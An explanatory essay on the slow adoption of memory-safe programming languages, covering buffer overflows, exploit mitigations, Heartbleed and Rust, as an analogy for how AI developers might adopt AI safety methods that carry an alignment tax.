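# The slow move to memory-safe programming languages, and what it suggests about the adoption of costly AI safety measures

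## Memory safety, its costs, and the question it raises for AI

A program is memory-safe if it can access only memory it validly holds, within that memory's bounds and lifetime. Java, Python, Go, Swift and Rust enforce this by default, but C and C++ do not. Much foundational software is written in C and C++, including operating systems, web browsers, and the code that decodes images and video. In *Secure by Design*, Google security engineers Rebert and Kern (2024) trace the first report of memory-safety flaws to 1972. In *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) write that these flaws have made up around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit) in every major piece of systems software for more than two decades.

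Safer languages existed for most of that time, but they cost more to run or adopt, and developers largely did not use them for the software that most needed them. AI developers may face a similar choice, because some methods that make AI systems safer also cost more.

### How a program loses control of its memory

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered slots. Each slot holds one byte, enough for one letter of English text, and the slot's number is its address. A pointer is a value that holds an address, much as a slip of paper can hold a street address. The slip holds only the address, so it reads the same after the house is demolished. A buffer is a run of neighbouring slots that a program reserves for a piece of data, such as a name that a user types in.

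This short C function reads a name and prints a greeting:

```c
void greet(void) {
    char name[16];                 /* reserve 16 bytes */
    gets(name);                    /* copy in what the user types */
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The buffer has room for fifteen letters and a zero byte that marks the end. `gets` receives the buffer's address but not its size, so it keeps copying until the line of input ends. If a user types forty letters, the last twenty-five bytes (counting the end marker) overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. Writing more data into a buffer than it can hold is called a buffer overflow, and C does not prevent it. According to Rutgers University's course guide to memory attacks, the processor checks permissions on whole pages of memory, not the bounds of an array, so the write usually succeeds without an error.

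How bad this is depends on what lies next to the buffer. While a function runs, its local variables usually sit in a region called the stack, together with a return address, which is where the processor should continue once the function ends. In the conventional layout on x86 processors, the return address sits above the local variables and arrays fill upwards, so an overflow moves towards the return address. An attacker who picks the input carefully can replace that address with another, and the processor jumps there when `greet` finishes.

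In the simplest version of the attack, the new address points back into the buffer, where the attacker has entered machine instructions instead of a name. This can work because computers still keep code and data in the same memory, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out. That design dates from 1945. Many systems now block instructions stored on the stack from running, so attackers instead direct the processor to useful fragments of code already in the program. Either way, they gain whatever access the program had, which for a network service can mean control of a machine they could never have logged in to.

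An overflow can do harm without reaching the return address. It can flip a nearby variable that records whether a user has permission to do something, and the program then runs its own instructions in order but does the wrong thing. Reading past the end of a buffer is dangerous too. *What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, an explainer based on a blog post by the engineer Alex Gaynor, describes a program that stores to-do lists for many users, where a request for the eleventh item of a ten-item list may return the first item of another user's list.

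The other classic error concerns time. Programs reserve longer-lived data in a region called the heap, and in C the programmer must hand each block back when the program has finished with it:

```c
struct session {
    void (*on_close)(void);        /* address of a function to run at logout */
    char user[24];
};

struct session *s = malloc(sizeof(struct session));   /* reserve a block */
/* ... the program fills in the session and uses it ... */
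free(s);                                              /* hand it back */
/* ... many lines later ... */
s->on_close();                                        /* use it anyway */
```

After `free`, the pointer `s` still holds the old address. The program may meanwhile reuse that block for something else, such as a message from an attacker. In that case, the last line treats the first bytes of the message as the address of a function and jumps to it. Using a pointer after freeing its memory is called a use-after-free error. These errors are hard to track down because any crash tends to occur far from the line that caused it, and different people may have written the code that frees the memory and the code that later uses the pointer.

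Spatial safety means that every access stays within the bounds of the intended piece of memory, and a buffer overflow violates it. Temporal safety means that every access happens during that memory's lifetime, and a use-after-free violates it. There are a few other categories, such as reading memory before the program has written to it, which *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) treats as a third broad class, but the overflow and the use-after-free are the typical cases. Neither spatial nor temporal flaws dominate everywhere, as Rebert and Kern put the temporal share of serious memory-safety flaws at 51% in the Chrome browser and 20% in Android in 2022.

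Programmers can't reliably prevent memory bugs just by being more careful. Nearly every line of C touches memory, and each such line is safe only if some condition holds in every state the program could reach, including states that an attacker steers it into. Programmers get this wrong at a low rate, but that still produces many bugs over millions of lines. Testing catches fewer of them than one might hope. Rebert and Kern cite a severe 2023 flaw in the code for the WebP image format that automated testing missed, even though it had exercised 97.55% of the relevant file.

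### How languages prevent it

Languages have three main ways of ruling these errors out.

Run-time bounds checks prevent the overflow. The program stores each buffer's length alongside it and compares every index with that length before reading or writing. If the index is too large, the program raises an error, and may stop, before overwriting anything. An attacker may still be able to crash the program this way, but not take it over. Compilers (the tools that turn source code into machine instructions) can drop a check wherever they can prove it unnecessary.

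Use-after-free is a harder problem because whether a block of memory is still in use depends on every pointer in the program that might lead to it, whereas a length is a single number stored next to the data. Pointers can also sit inside blocks that other pointers lead to, and these chains can form loops. When a program frees a block, there is no quick way to find the pointers that still refer to it.

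Garbage collection, the method of Java and Go, takes the decision away from the programmer. A part of the language's own machinery works out which blocks the program can still reach through some chain of pointers and recycles only the rest. No usable pointer can then outlive its memory. (Swift uses a relative of this, reference counting, which keeps a tally of the pointers to each block.)

With compile-time rules, the compiler checks a program before it runs and rejects it unless it can rule out that a pointer could outlast the memory it points to. Rust does this with rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data. Rebert and Kern called it the only mature, production-ready language that gives temporal safety to large classes of code without run-time machinery. Rust still needs bounds checks to prevent the overflow, as Java and Go do.

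### Three different costs

People who say that memory safety is expensive can mean quite different things by it.

Run-time overhead is the extra computing time or memory that a protection uses while the program runs. Bounds checks can add very little. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes switching on checks in the standard C++ library across the company's servers, with an average overhead of 0.30%. The checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs. They cover only the library's own data structures, so checking every access would presumably add somewhat more overhead. Engineers also kept unchecked access in a handful of places where speed mattered most.

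In *Distilling the Real Cost of Production Garbage Collectors*, Cai, Blackburn and colleagues (2021) measured the overhead of the five garbage collectors that came with a then-current version of Java. Java programs can't run without memory management, so the researchers could not time the difference directly. They subtracted the collection work they could identify from each run and took the lowest remainder as their estimate of the time and processor cycles the program alone would use. That remainder still includes some collection work, so the results are lower bounds. With a modest amount of memory, programs took at least 7 to 82% longer and used at least 6 to 92% more processor cycles. Extra memory or spare processors can offset much of this slowdown. A company running a web service can often buy them, which is one reason such services have used garbage-collected languages for decades.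 Developers of an operating system kernel cannot count on that option. According to Watson and colleagues, developers of low-level and speed-critical software had no memory-safe language available until Rust became viable over the past decade.

Safe languages differ in how much effort they add to writing new code. Garbage collection adds very little, and many developers like it for that reason. Rust adds more, because the programmer has to arrange the code so that the compiler can verify it is safe, and structures in which pieces of data refer to each other in a circle are awkward to build. It isn't clear that Rust takes more effort overall, since hours spent getting code to compile replace hours spent hunting for a corrupted pointer, and Watson and colleagues mention signs that Rust made Android's developers more productive.

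Switching cost is the one-off cost of moving people, tools and existing code to a new technology. It includes retraining staff, hiring for different skills and rebuilding the systems that test and ship the software. The largest item is moving the installed base, meaning the code already in use. Google (2025) reported having on the order of a billion lines of C++ and something like ten thousand developers. Watson and colleagues quote an industry estimate of about $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. That round number comes from one slide in a 2024 presentation, so it should be treated only as an order of magnitude, but most organisations could not afford even a tenth of it. Rewriting also has an opportunity cost, since engineers who rewrite working code are not building the features that customers ask for.

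These costs depend on whether a project has existing code. A team starting a new project faces run-time overhead, the work of writing the code, and some training. A team with twenty years of C++ faces all of these, and must also rewrite the old code if it wants the whole program to be safe. An invention can therefore remove one cost and leave another almost unchanged. For example, a memory-safe language as fast as C removes the run-time overhead but does not, by itself, make the billion lines of existing code safe.

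### Safety as a matter of degree

Every memory-safe language lets programmers bypass its protections. In Rust, programmers can mark blocks of code as `unsafe`, which lets them use operations the compiler cannot check. Java has `sun.misc.Unsafe`, and Python has the `ctypes` module for calling C code. Gaynor argues in *Defining the memory safe problem* that these features do not make the languages unsafe, because what counts is what a language allows by default. The engines that run safe languages are a bigger exception. Watson and colleagues note that the engines for Java, JavaScript and Python are often written in C or C++. A web page's JavaScript may be memory-safe while the browser component that runs it has an exploitable overflow.

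In *Memory Safety is a Red Herring*, Klabnik observes that every useful program calls the operating system, which does not offer memory-safe interfaces, so a strict definition of memory safety would class every useful program as unsafe and help no one. Klabnik cares instead about a clear line between safe code, which is the default, and a marked region for dangerous operations, because it gives programmers at least a place to start looking when something goes wrong.

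*FRESCO* is less forgiving. *FRESCO* (2026), a paper on enforcing temporal safety with CHERI, a processor design that checks pointers in hardware, holds that partial memory safety "is not a graceful degradation" but a weaker property altogether. One error among millions of lines can hand over the whole machine, so a protection that covers all kinds of memory but one leaves attackers with a way in. (The paper's own design has such a gap, for variables that go out of use partway through a function.)

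That argument is right about guarantees, but it seems too strong as a guide to what a software maker should do. Attackers have to find the remaining hole, and a few hundred suspect lines give them far less to search than ten million. A few hundred lines are also manageable for reviewers. Counts of vulnerabilities, which are most of the evidence on whether safer languages work, can therefore fall a long way in a program that nobody could certify as safe. The counts also leave out a lot. A safe language does not prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check a password, and Gaynor sees no empirical support for the idea that it makes them rarer.

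### The same problem in AI

The alignment tax is what an AI developer gives up in capability, money or time by using a safer method instead of the best unsafe one. It ranges from zero, if the safer system performs just as well, to total, if making the system safe would leave it useless.

LessWrong's *Alignment tax* expects the truth to lie between those extremes. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to try to do what people want, as Christiano (2020) frames it in *Current work in AI alignment*. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by finding safe methods that cost less.

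Memory safety has a record of both: governments have pressed software makers to bear the cost of switching, and Rust cut the run-time overhead that had kept safe languages out of low-level software. The three costs carry over to AI at least roughly. A safety method might use extra computing power every time a model answers, take more work to build into a new model, or force a company to rework systems it already runs and sells.

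The incentives look similar too. Watson and colleagues suspect a market failure in memory safety, because a vendor that skips the protection saves money at once, while the damage comes later and falls mostly on other people. If AI developers are in the same position, showing that a safety method works will not be enough to get them to use it. How soon would developers adopt an AI safety method that works but costs more, and what would make them do it?

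## From the 1970s to 2014: a known flaw that was contained, not removed

Security specialists described this kind of flaw in 1972, the year C appeared. James Anderson's planning study on computer security for the US Air Force, quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), discussed an operating system that copied small amounts of data between its own memory and a user's. The copying code did not properly check the addresses it received, so a user could overwrite part of the operating system with new instructions and "seize control of the machine". This is the same kind of error as the stack overflow that attackers later made famous, because the program writes to memory without checking that it is allowed to. But the passage mentions neither a stack nor a buffer that is too short, so calling it a clear account of a stack overflow, as the blog post does, reads a little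 too much into it.

Anderson's study also described an attack on a shared Honeywell computer. Its FORTRAN system checked array bounds while programs ran, at least in the main program, and this blocked the attackers' first idea. They got in instead through a statement that let a program treat any number it had stored as an address and jump to it.

The study also reported that many systems handed memory from one user to the next without erasing it, so the second user could search it for the first user's passwords. Erasing it would have solved the problem, but the overhead was high and "most users are unwilling to pay this penalty".

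A remedy for the overflow was even older. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare designed a compiler for ALGOL 60, an early high-level language, at Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that programs built with this compiler checked every array access against the array's upper and lower bounds. The company delivered the first version in 1963. Many years later it asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks to make their programs run faster. The customers unanimously urged the company not to provide one, because they knew how often the checks caught errors in real use.

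These customers had more reason than most to care about efficiency, because memory was so scarce on their machines that a program one word too long could not run. Hoare was dismayed that language designers and users had still not learned the lesson by 1980, and thought that in any respectable branch of engineering, the law would long ago have required such precautions.

Hoare's story comes from one company, and its customers had used checked programs for years before it asked them whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off. By then they had seen the errors that the checks caught, while a programmer who has never had the checks mainly sees that they slow programs down. Hoare's customers also wanted protection from their own mistakes, not from attackers.

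### The flaw becomes public

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), cites estimates that the Morris worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines at its height. It infected the same machines repeatedly until some were too overloaded to work, but it did not destroy data.

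The worm could enter a computer through `fingerd`, a service that told people who was logged in. `fingerd` read a line of input with `gets`, the function in the `greet` example above, and the worm sent it more than the buffer could hold. The excess changed what the program did next. The worm also used a debugging option that many sites had left switched on in their mail software, guessed passwords, and exploited machines that accepted logins from trusted computers without a password. A memory-safe `fingerd` would have closed only the first of these routes.

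Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere published fixes within days, but `gets` stayed in the C library. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, observed that the coming official standard for C would include `gets` and similar functions. He expected programmers to keep using them, and to introduce new flaws as memories of the worm faded.

That forecast held up. Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford traced more than 25% of reported security flaws to buffer overflows, and suggested that the world's infrastructure might be safer if Unix's developers had used Cobol, an old business language, instead of C. The C standards committee did not remove `gets` until 2011.

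Detailed knowledge of how to exploit an overflow spread widely only in 1996, when the online hacker magazine *Phrack* published *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, a tutorial with worked examples by Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One. Levy opened by noting a large recent increase in overflows that people were finding and exploiting, so the tutorial did not start the trend, but it presumably let more people take part.

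Shostack + Friends credit the article with a more useful effect, because they think open discussion of the technique led the makers of compilers and operating systems to build in defences. The dates fit, since researchers presented the first such defence in 1998, two years after the article and 26 years after Anderson's study. But attacks were already increasing and the internet was growing quickly, so software makers might have responded at about the same time anyway.

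### Why C kept the operating systems and lost the applications

Despite all this, programmers mostly kept using C for low-level software. Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022), in *Buying down risk*, give several reasons. C translates easily into fast machine instructions. It lets a programmer refer to a specific location in memory regardless of what is stored there, which an operating system must do to exchange data with a disk or a network card. That freedom also makes C unsafe, so its designers could not simply have removed the danger and kept the rest.

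The other main reason was precedent. Bell Labs programmers rewrote most of Unix in C in 1973, and universities and companies then copied and adapted it. People who wrote software for Unix therefore already had C compilers and libraries. Programmers also used C for later operating systems and for the compilers of many newer languages. Programs in almost any other language could call a C library without taking on a second garbage collector. Each new piece of C software made C a more sensible choice for the next project.

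Applications, by contrast, moved to languages that manage memory automatically. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, and over the next decade companies adopted it, and later Microsoft's similar C#, for business software such as banking systems and online shops. Python, PHP and JavaScript spread through websites and smaller programs.

The overhead was sizable, as Cai and colleagues later found when they measured Java's garbage collectors. But a program that spends most of its time waiting for a database or a network can lose some processor speed without its users noticing. In return, companies got easier programming and could run the same compiled Java program on many kinds of computer. Protection from memory attacks was a by-product, and few companies would probably have switched for that alone.

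In the 1980s, the US defence department began to require Ada, a language with run-time bounds checks, for its new software, but it dropped the requirement in 1997.

By the 2000s, a large share of new software was memory-safe, but unsafe code remained in operating systems, browsers, media decoders, network services and the engines that ran the safe languages. Flaws in this code were serious because much of it is the first to handle data from untrusted sources, and an attacker who takes over an operating system also controls every safe program running on it.

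### Attempts to make C itself safe

Careful programming helped but didn't prevent every overflow. Programmers could replace `gets` with functions that take a maximum length, but setting that length one too high still allows an overflow. *Buffer Overflows* (2015), a summary of a paper by Crispin Cowan and colleagues, mentions such a flaw in `lprm`, a small printing utility that people had already audited for these problems.

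A more ambitious idea was to keep the existing C code and have a tool insert the missing checks. This was hard because a C pointer holds only an address. When a program follows a pointer, it has no record of where the buffer ends, so it cannot check whether the address is inside the buffer.

Two research projects published in 2002, Cyclone and CCured, solved this with "fat pointers". A fat pointer holds an address together with the lowest and highest addresses that the program may reach through it. The program can then easily check each access before making it.

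*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of defences against memory attacks, judged both systems impractical for large programs, for reasons unrelated to speed. Programmers had to annotate their source code, and fat pointers changed how data lay in memory. In the earlier `session` example, the user's name starts 8 bytes into the block on a modern computer, just after an ordinary pointer. If the pointer grew to 24 bytes, the name would start 24 bytes in, but a library compiled in the usual way would still read it from 8 bytes in. To use such a system fully, a company had to recompile all the code its program used, including libraries whose source code it might not have.

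SoftBound (2009) avoided the change in layout by leaving each pointer as it was and keeping the bounds in a separate table. The compiler added instructions to copy the bounds whenever the program copied a pointer and to check them whenever it used one. Its developers proved mathematically that this catches every spatial error if the whole program is protected.

CETS (2010) extended the method to use-after-free errors. It gives each block a unique number and stores that number with the bounds of every pointer to the block. A central list records which numbers are still valid. Freeing a block changes one entry in the list, so any remaining pointer to the block fails its next check, and the program doesn't have to search for those pointers.

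SoftBound and CETS together gave ordinary C programs full memory safety without rewriting, but made them much slower. According to figures that Szekeres and colleagues collected, programs took 116% longer to run on average and 300% longer in the worst case. SoftBound alone, which ignores use-after-free errors, added 67% on average. Mixing protected and unprotected code also remained a problem. If an unprotected library changed a pointer, nothing updated the table, and the next check could stop a correct program.

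Another line of research attached the bounds to blocks of memory instead of pointers, which made it easier to work with ordinary libraries. A 1997 system by Richard Jones and Paul Kelly took this approach and made programs run 11 to 12 times slower. A successor, CRED, made them only about twice as slow, but it did so by limiting its checks to text. In 2009, Baggy Bounds Checking reduced the overhead to 60% by rounding the size of every block up to a power of two, which wasted some memory but made the bounds very quick to look up.

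These systems gave weaker protection than SoftBound because they could not detect an overflow from one part of a block into another. After twelve years of work, the best of them still gave incomplete safety and made programs take more than 50% longer to run.

### Three mitigations and how attackers got round them

Software makers adopted mitigations, which leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit. By 2013, three of them were standard.

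The first was the stack canary, named after the birds that warned miners of gas. It protects the return address:

1. When a function starts, code that the compiler has added places a secret random number between the local buffers and the return address.
2. An overflow that runs from a buffer towards the return address has to overwrite this number on the way.
3. Just before the function returns, more added code compares the number with the original. If it has changed, the program stops instead of jumping to the attacker's address.

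This slows programs by less than 1% on average and needs no changes to the source code. But it catches only writes that change the canary. If a bug lets an attacker choose an array index, they can write directly to the return address without changing the canary. If another bug lets them read the canary, they can overwrite it with the correct value. Many attacks don't involve a return address, and the canary check would miss the use-after-free in the `session` example.

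The second mitigation was non-executable memory. Processors can mark each page of memory with permissions, and operating systems began to mark the stack and the heap as data that the processor must not run as code. Machine instructions entered in place of a name therefore no longer work. This was in part a return to older practice, since according to *Buffer Overflows*, many earlier computers had kept their data areas non-executable, but later designs gave this up for performance. Once processors supported the permission in hardware, the slowdown was close to zero.

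Attackers responded by using code that was already in the program's memory. In the simplest version, they replaced the return address with the address of a library function, such as one that runs system commands.

Return-oriented programming took this further. Any large program contains thousands of short runs of instructions that end with a "return" instruction, which makes the processor fetch its next address from the stack. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with the addresses of these fragments, and the processor will run them one after another. Every instruction it runs is already part of the program's executable code, so the page permissions don't block it. According to Szekeres and colleagues, the standard C library alone usually has enough fragments for an attacker to build any computation.

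The third mitigation, address space layout randomisation, made those addresses hard to predict. The operating system puts the stack, the heap and the libraries at new random positions each time a program starts. An attacker who has to guess where a fragment is will usually guess wrong and crash the program.

This defence had several weaknesses. Most Linux distributions randomised the libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, so attackers could reuse fragments of its code. On 32-bit computers, there were so few possible positions that an attacker could keep guessing, or fill memory with so many copies of the attack code that a rough guess was good enough.

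The most damaging weakness of randomisation was the information leak. The operating system moves a library as a single piece, so the distances between its functions stay the same, and an attacker who can read one address inside the library can work out all the others. Memory bugs can expose such addresses, so attackers could defeat randomisation with the same kind of bug it was meant to contain.

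Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat both non-executable memory and randomisation, against targets including Adobe Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer. In five of them, the attacker ran a script inside the target program, as any web page can. One common method used a memory bug to change the stored length of a piece of text. The script then read past the end of the text into neighbouring memory and found the addresses it needed.

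An attacker who had once needed a single overflow now often needed two bugs and considerable skill. Watson and colleagues accept that mitigations made attacks harder in the short term, but they see the long-term result as an arms race. They add that the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities stayed roughly constant for over two decades.

That last figure isn't a fair test of mitigations, which change how much effort an attacker needs to exploit a bug and how many attackers give up, not how many bugs there are. The six exploits show that skilled attackers could still get through, but not how many others failed.

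### How much slowdown software makers would accept

Why did these three defences spread when stronger ones did not? Szekeres and colleagues concluded that protections with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption in production. They added that some people put the limit at 5%, as did the rules of a Microsoft security prize. Their evidence is a comparison of protections that were in use by 2013 with others that were not. Most of it appears here:

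| Protection | What it does | Average / worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBound with CETS | Full memory safety for C | 116% / 300% | No |
| SoftBound | Bounds checks on every pointer | 67% / 150% | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | Bounds checks on whole blocks | 60% / 127% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | Limits where the program can jump | 16% / 45% | No |
| Write integrity testing | Limits what each instruction can overwrite | 10% / 25% | No |
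| Full address randomisation (32-bit Linux) | Moves the main program as well as libraries | 10% / 26% | No |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% / 12% | No |
| Stack canaries | Detect overflows that reach a return address | 0% / 5% | Yes |
| Partial address randomisation | Moves libraries, stack and heap | 0% / 0% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | Stops data from running as code | 0% / 0% | Yes |

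The survey calls these numbers rough estimates. Most come from the developers of each tool, who used different computers and sometimes different test programs. The tests also kept the processor busy the whole time, so a program that often waits for a disk or a network would slow down less.

Every protection in wide use had almost no overhead on average, and the lowest overhead among the rejected protections was 5%. A limit anywhere between about 1% and 5% would therefore fit the table just as well as 10%.

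The rejected protections also had problems other than speed. Most had trouble working with existing libraries, and Szekeres and colleagues blame this, rather than overhead, for the failure of control-flow integrity and write integrity testing. Several of the tools were not publicly available, so software makers could not have adopted them.

The best evidence is full address randomisation on Linux. Distributions already randomised the addresses of libraries, and they could do the same for the main program by compiling it slightly differently. On 32-bit computers this made programs about 10% slower on average, and most distributions left it off for most programs. Nearly the same protection slows programs much less on 64-bit processors, and in 2016 the popular distribution Ubuntu turned it on by default for 64-bit PCs.

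The software industry has sometimes accepted a slowdown of more than 10% for safety. Companies that moved to Java often did, and Hoare's customers chose to keep their checks even on very slow machines. But they also got fewer crashes or easier programming in return. A mitigation for C gives a software maker none of the convenience of a safe language, and the attacks it prevents would usually have harmed someone else. The 10% figure is therefore best read as a rough limit for security add-ons to existing C and C++ programs, which were often written in those languages for speed.

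### Heartbleed

In April 2014, security researchers announced a bug in OpenSSL, a free C library that encrypts connections for a large part of the web. They called it Heartbleed, after a feature named the heartbeat. One computer sends another a short piece of text, and the other sends the same text back to show that the connection is still alive. The message also states how long the text is, and OpenSSL relied on that number without checking it. In simplified form, the faulty line was:

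```c
memcpy(reply, text, claimed_length);   /* copy as many bytes as the sender claims */
```

A sender could supply a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive that byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That could include other users' passwords or the secret key the server used to prove its identity. The sender could repeat the request as often as they liked, normally without leaving a trace in the server's logs. OpenSSL had shipped with the bug for two years, and roughly half a million trusted websites were vulnerable when it was disclosed. The fix made OpenSSL compare the claimed length with the real one and ignore the message if they did not match.

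None of the three standard mitigations could help. The bug read past the end of a buffer but wrote nothing there, so it left every canary intact. The attacker ran no code on the server and needed no addresses. Szekeres and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that, among the approaches they examined, only memory safety itself or scrambling all of a program's data in memory could stop information leaks.

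A bounds check of the kind Hoare described would have stopped the copy at the end of the message. Safe languages do not prevent every leak of this type. A program that reuses one large buffer without clearing it can still send out old contents, much like the unerased memory in Anderson's study, but it can't send out memory from outside that buffer.

Heartbleed did bring such software more attention and money. OpenSSL had been an extreme case of under-investment in security, with about $2,000 a year in donations and one full-time developer. Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies agreed to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects through a new fund at the Linux Foundation. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, made their own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL, and removed a lot of old code. Google made another version, BoringSSL.

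OpenSSL stayed in C, and both new versions started from its C code. In 2014, developers who wanted a memory-safe language without a garbage collector for this sort of work still had no widely used option.

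## 2015 to 2021: Rust and the count of memory-safety bugs

Rust 1.0 came out on 15 May 2015, a little over a year after Heartbleed. It gave programmers memory safety without a garbage collector, at roughly the speed of C++. In exchange, they had to write their programs in a form that the compiler could check, and many found this hard to learn.

Rust began in 2006 as a personal project of Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. (He is not the Tony Hoare whose ALGOL compiler checked array bounds in the 1960s.) GitHub's *Why Rust is the most admired language among developers* (2023) traces the idea to a software crash that put the lift in Graydon Hoare's apartment building out of order. The first version of Rust could barely run small demonstrations. In *10 Years of Stable Rust*, Graydon Hoare (2025) recalls that it had essentially no type checker, produced very slow code,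 and was already close to the limit of what one unpaid person could build.

Mozilla funded Rust from 2009 to 2020, which immediately quadrupled the team. From 2012 Mozilla also funded Servo, an experimental browser engine written in Rust, and Rust's designers learned from it what a large program needed. Dozens of engineers worked on the two projects.

They also built on earlier work. Rust's memory rules derive from decades of academic research, including Cyclone, the safer version of C that had proved impractical for large programs. Rust produces fast machine instructions using LLVM, a shared compiler component that Apple and other companies had helped fund. *Boiling the Ocean, Incrementally* (2017), an account by an engineer who helped bring Rust into Firefox, credits LLVM with letting Rust match the speed of C++ without repeating decades of work.

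Rust made memory safety easier for others to adopt, but it was expensive to develop. Hoare calls Mozilla's investment "very unusual, very improbable", which makes sense because any competitor could use the result for free.

### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Rust limits what programmers can do with pointers, so that the compiler can rule out use-after-free errors by reading the source code.

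The first part of the method is ownership, which Fulton, Chan and colleagues (2021) summarise as three rules in *Benefits and Drawbacks of Adopting a Secure Programming Language*. Each value has a variable that owns it. It has only one owner at a time. When the owner goes out of scope, meaning that the program leaves the section of code where that variable exists, the value's memory is freed. The compiler can therefore work out where to free each block of memory, so the programmer doesn't have to.

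The compiler rejects this program:

```rust
fn close(user: String) {               // takes ownership of the text
    println!("Closing {}", user);
}                                      // user goes out of scope: free the text

fn main() {
    let name = String::from("alice");  // name owns the text
    close(name);                       // ownership moves into close
    println!("Goodbye, {}", name);     // error: name no longer owns the text
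}
```

The last line of `main` would read memory that the program had already freed, the same mistake as in the C `session` example. A C compiler will usually compile code with this mistake. Rust's compiler rejects the program and shows the line where `name` lost its value.

But `close` only needs to look at the text, not own it. In the corrected version, `main` lends it the text:

```rust
fn close(user: &String) {              // borrows the text
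    println!("Closing {}", user);
}                                      // the loan ends, and nothing is freed

fn main() {
    let name = String::from("alice");
    close(&name);                      // lend the text to close
    println!("Goodbye, {}", name);     // accepted
}                                      // name goes out of scope: free the text
```

The `&` marks a reference, a pointer that gives access to a value without owning it. Creating one is called borrowing. A program may have any number of references that only read a value, or a single reference that can change it, but not both at once.

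This rule prevents a common kind of use-after-free. A program might hold a pointer to the third item in a list and then add an item at the end. If the list has run out of room, the program copies it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, so the pointer leads to freed memory. Rust rejects the addition if the program later uses its reference to the third item.

Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a real bug in the company's Edge browser. The browser took a pointer to a buffer that belonged to a JavaScript object, then read another value from the page. Reading that value could run more of the page's JavaScript, which could free the buffer, and the browser then used the old pointer. Edge had a garbage collector for JavaScript objects, but it did not track pointers into the middle of an object.

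The third part is the lifetime, the stretch of code in which a reference is valid. The compiler checks that a reference's lifetime never extends beyond the life of the value. If the first version of `close` tried to return a reference to `user`, the compiler would reject the code, because the text is freed when `close` ends. The compiler works out most lifetimes itself, but the programmer sometimes has to write down which reference a result depends on, as when a function takes several references and returns one. These notes only tell the compiler what to check and don't keep any value alive longer.

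All this happens before the program runs, so it adds no run-time overhead. Preventing buffer overflows still requires bounds checks at run time, because the compiler often can't know how long a list will be. Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* (2019) translates an overflow from Firefox's old C++ code literally into Rust. The compiler accepts the faulty line, but the program stops at the bad index before it can read past the end of the list.

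### What an unsafe block permits

Some correct programs break the ownership rules. In a doubly linked list, each item points to the next item and to the one before it, so most items have two pointers to them and no obvious single owner. Programmers usually get such structures from a library that implements the difficult parts in `unsafe` blocks.

An `unsafe` block allows five extra operations:

- following a raw pointer, an address that the compiler does not track, as in C
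- calling a function marked as unsafe, which includes functions written in C
- reading or changing a global variable that other code can also change
- implementing an unsafe trait, which is a promise about a type that the compiler cannot verify
- reading a field of a union, a piece of memory that can hold different kinds of data at different times

Rust's other checks stay on inside an `unsafe` block. Putting the last line of the rejected program in one would not help, because the compiler would still reject the use of `name` after it had lost its value. Ordinary array accesses also keep their bounds checks. But a mistake with a raw pointer inside the block can corrupt memory that safe code relies on, so the effects may appear anywhere in the program.

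Fulton and colleagues interviewed 16 professional developers who had worked with Rust or tried to introduce it, and surveyed 178 people from Rust's online forums. Of those surveyed, 72% had used unsafe blocks, most often to call code in other languages. Only 28% reported that their employer had a procedure for reviewing unsafe code. The blocks show reviewers which code to check, but many companies had apparently not made anyone responsible for doing so.

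### Firefox's style engine

Firefox was probably the first widely used product to depend on Rust for a major component, and Mozilla chose Rust mainly for speed. A browser's style engine works out the colour, size and font of everything on a page. Once it knows the style of an element, it can calculate the styles of the elements inside it independently of each other, so several processor cores can share the work.

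Mozilla had tried this twice in C++, and both attempts failed. Parallel code is hard to get right because of data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. Rust's borrowing rule largely prevents data races too, because while one thread can change a value, no other thread can use it. The compiler also checks which kinds of data can safely pass between threads.

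By 2015, Servo had a fast parallel style engine. But a browser has to display every existing web page correctly, and *Boiling the Ocean, Incrementally* estimates that rebuilding all the features those pages use would have taken thousands of engineer-years. Late that year, a few engineers proposed moving individual parts of Servo into Firefox instead. Two employees started on the style engine, and a volunteer joined them after a few months. In June 2016, their prototype displayed Wikipedia quickly enough to persuade Mozilla's management to assign more people.

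Firefox released the new engine in November 2017. According to Matthews's *The Story of Stylo*, 85,000 lines of Rust replaced 160,000 lines of C++, in a browser with 9 million lines of C and C++. The Rust Blog's *Fearless Concurrency in Firefox Quantum* (2017) reports that Amazon's homepage loaded 30% faster, though the project presumably picked a flattering example.

This is good evidence that the safe language made the difference, because the same organisation had failed twice at the same task in C++. But the third attempt also drew on several years of research on Servo, and the engineers could redesign the engine instead of adapting the old one. Mozilla was also an unusual user of Rust, because it had funded the language and employed many of the people who made it, and could ask them for help.

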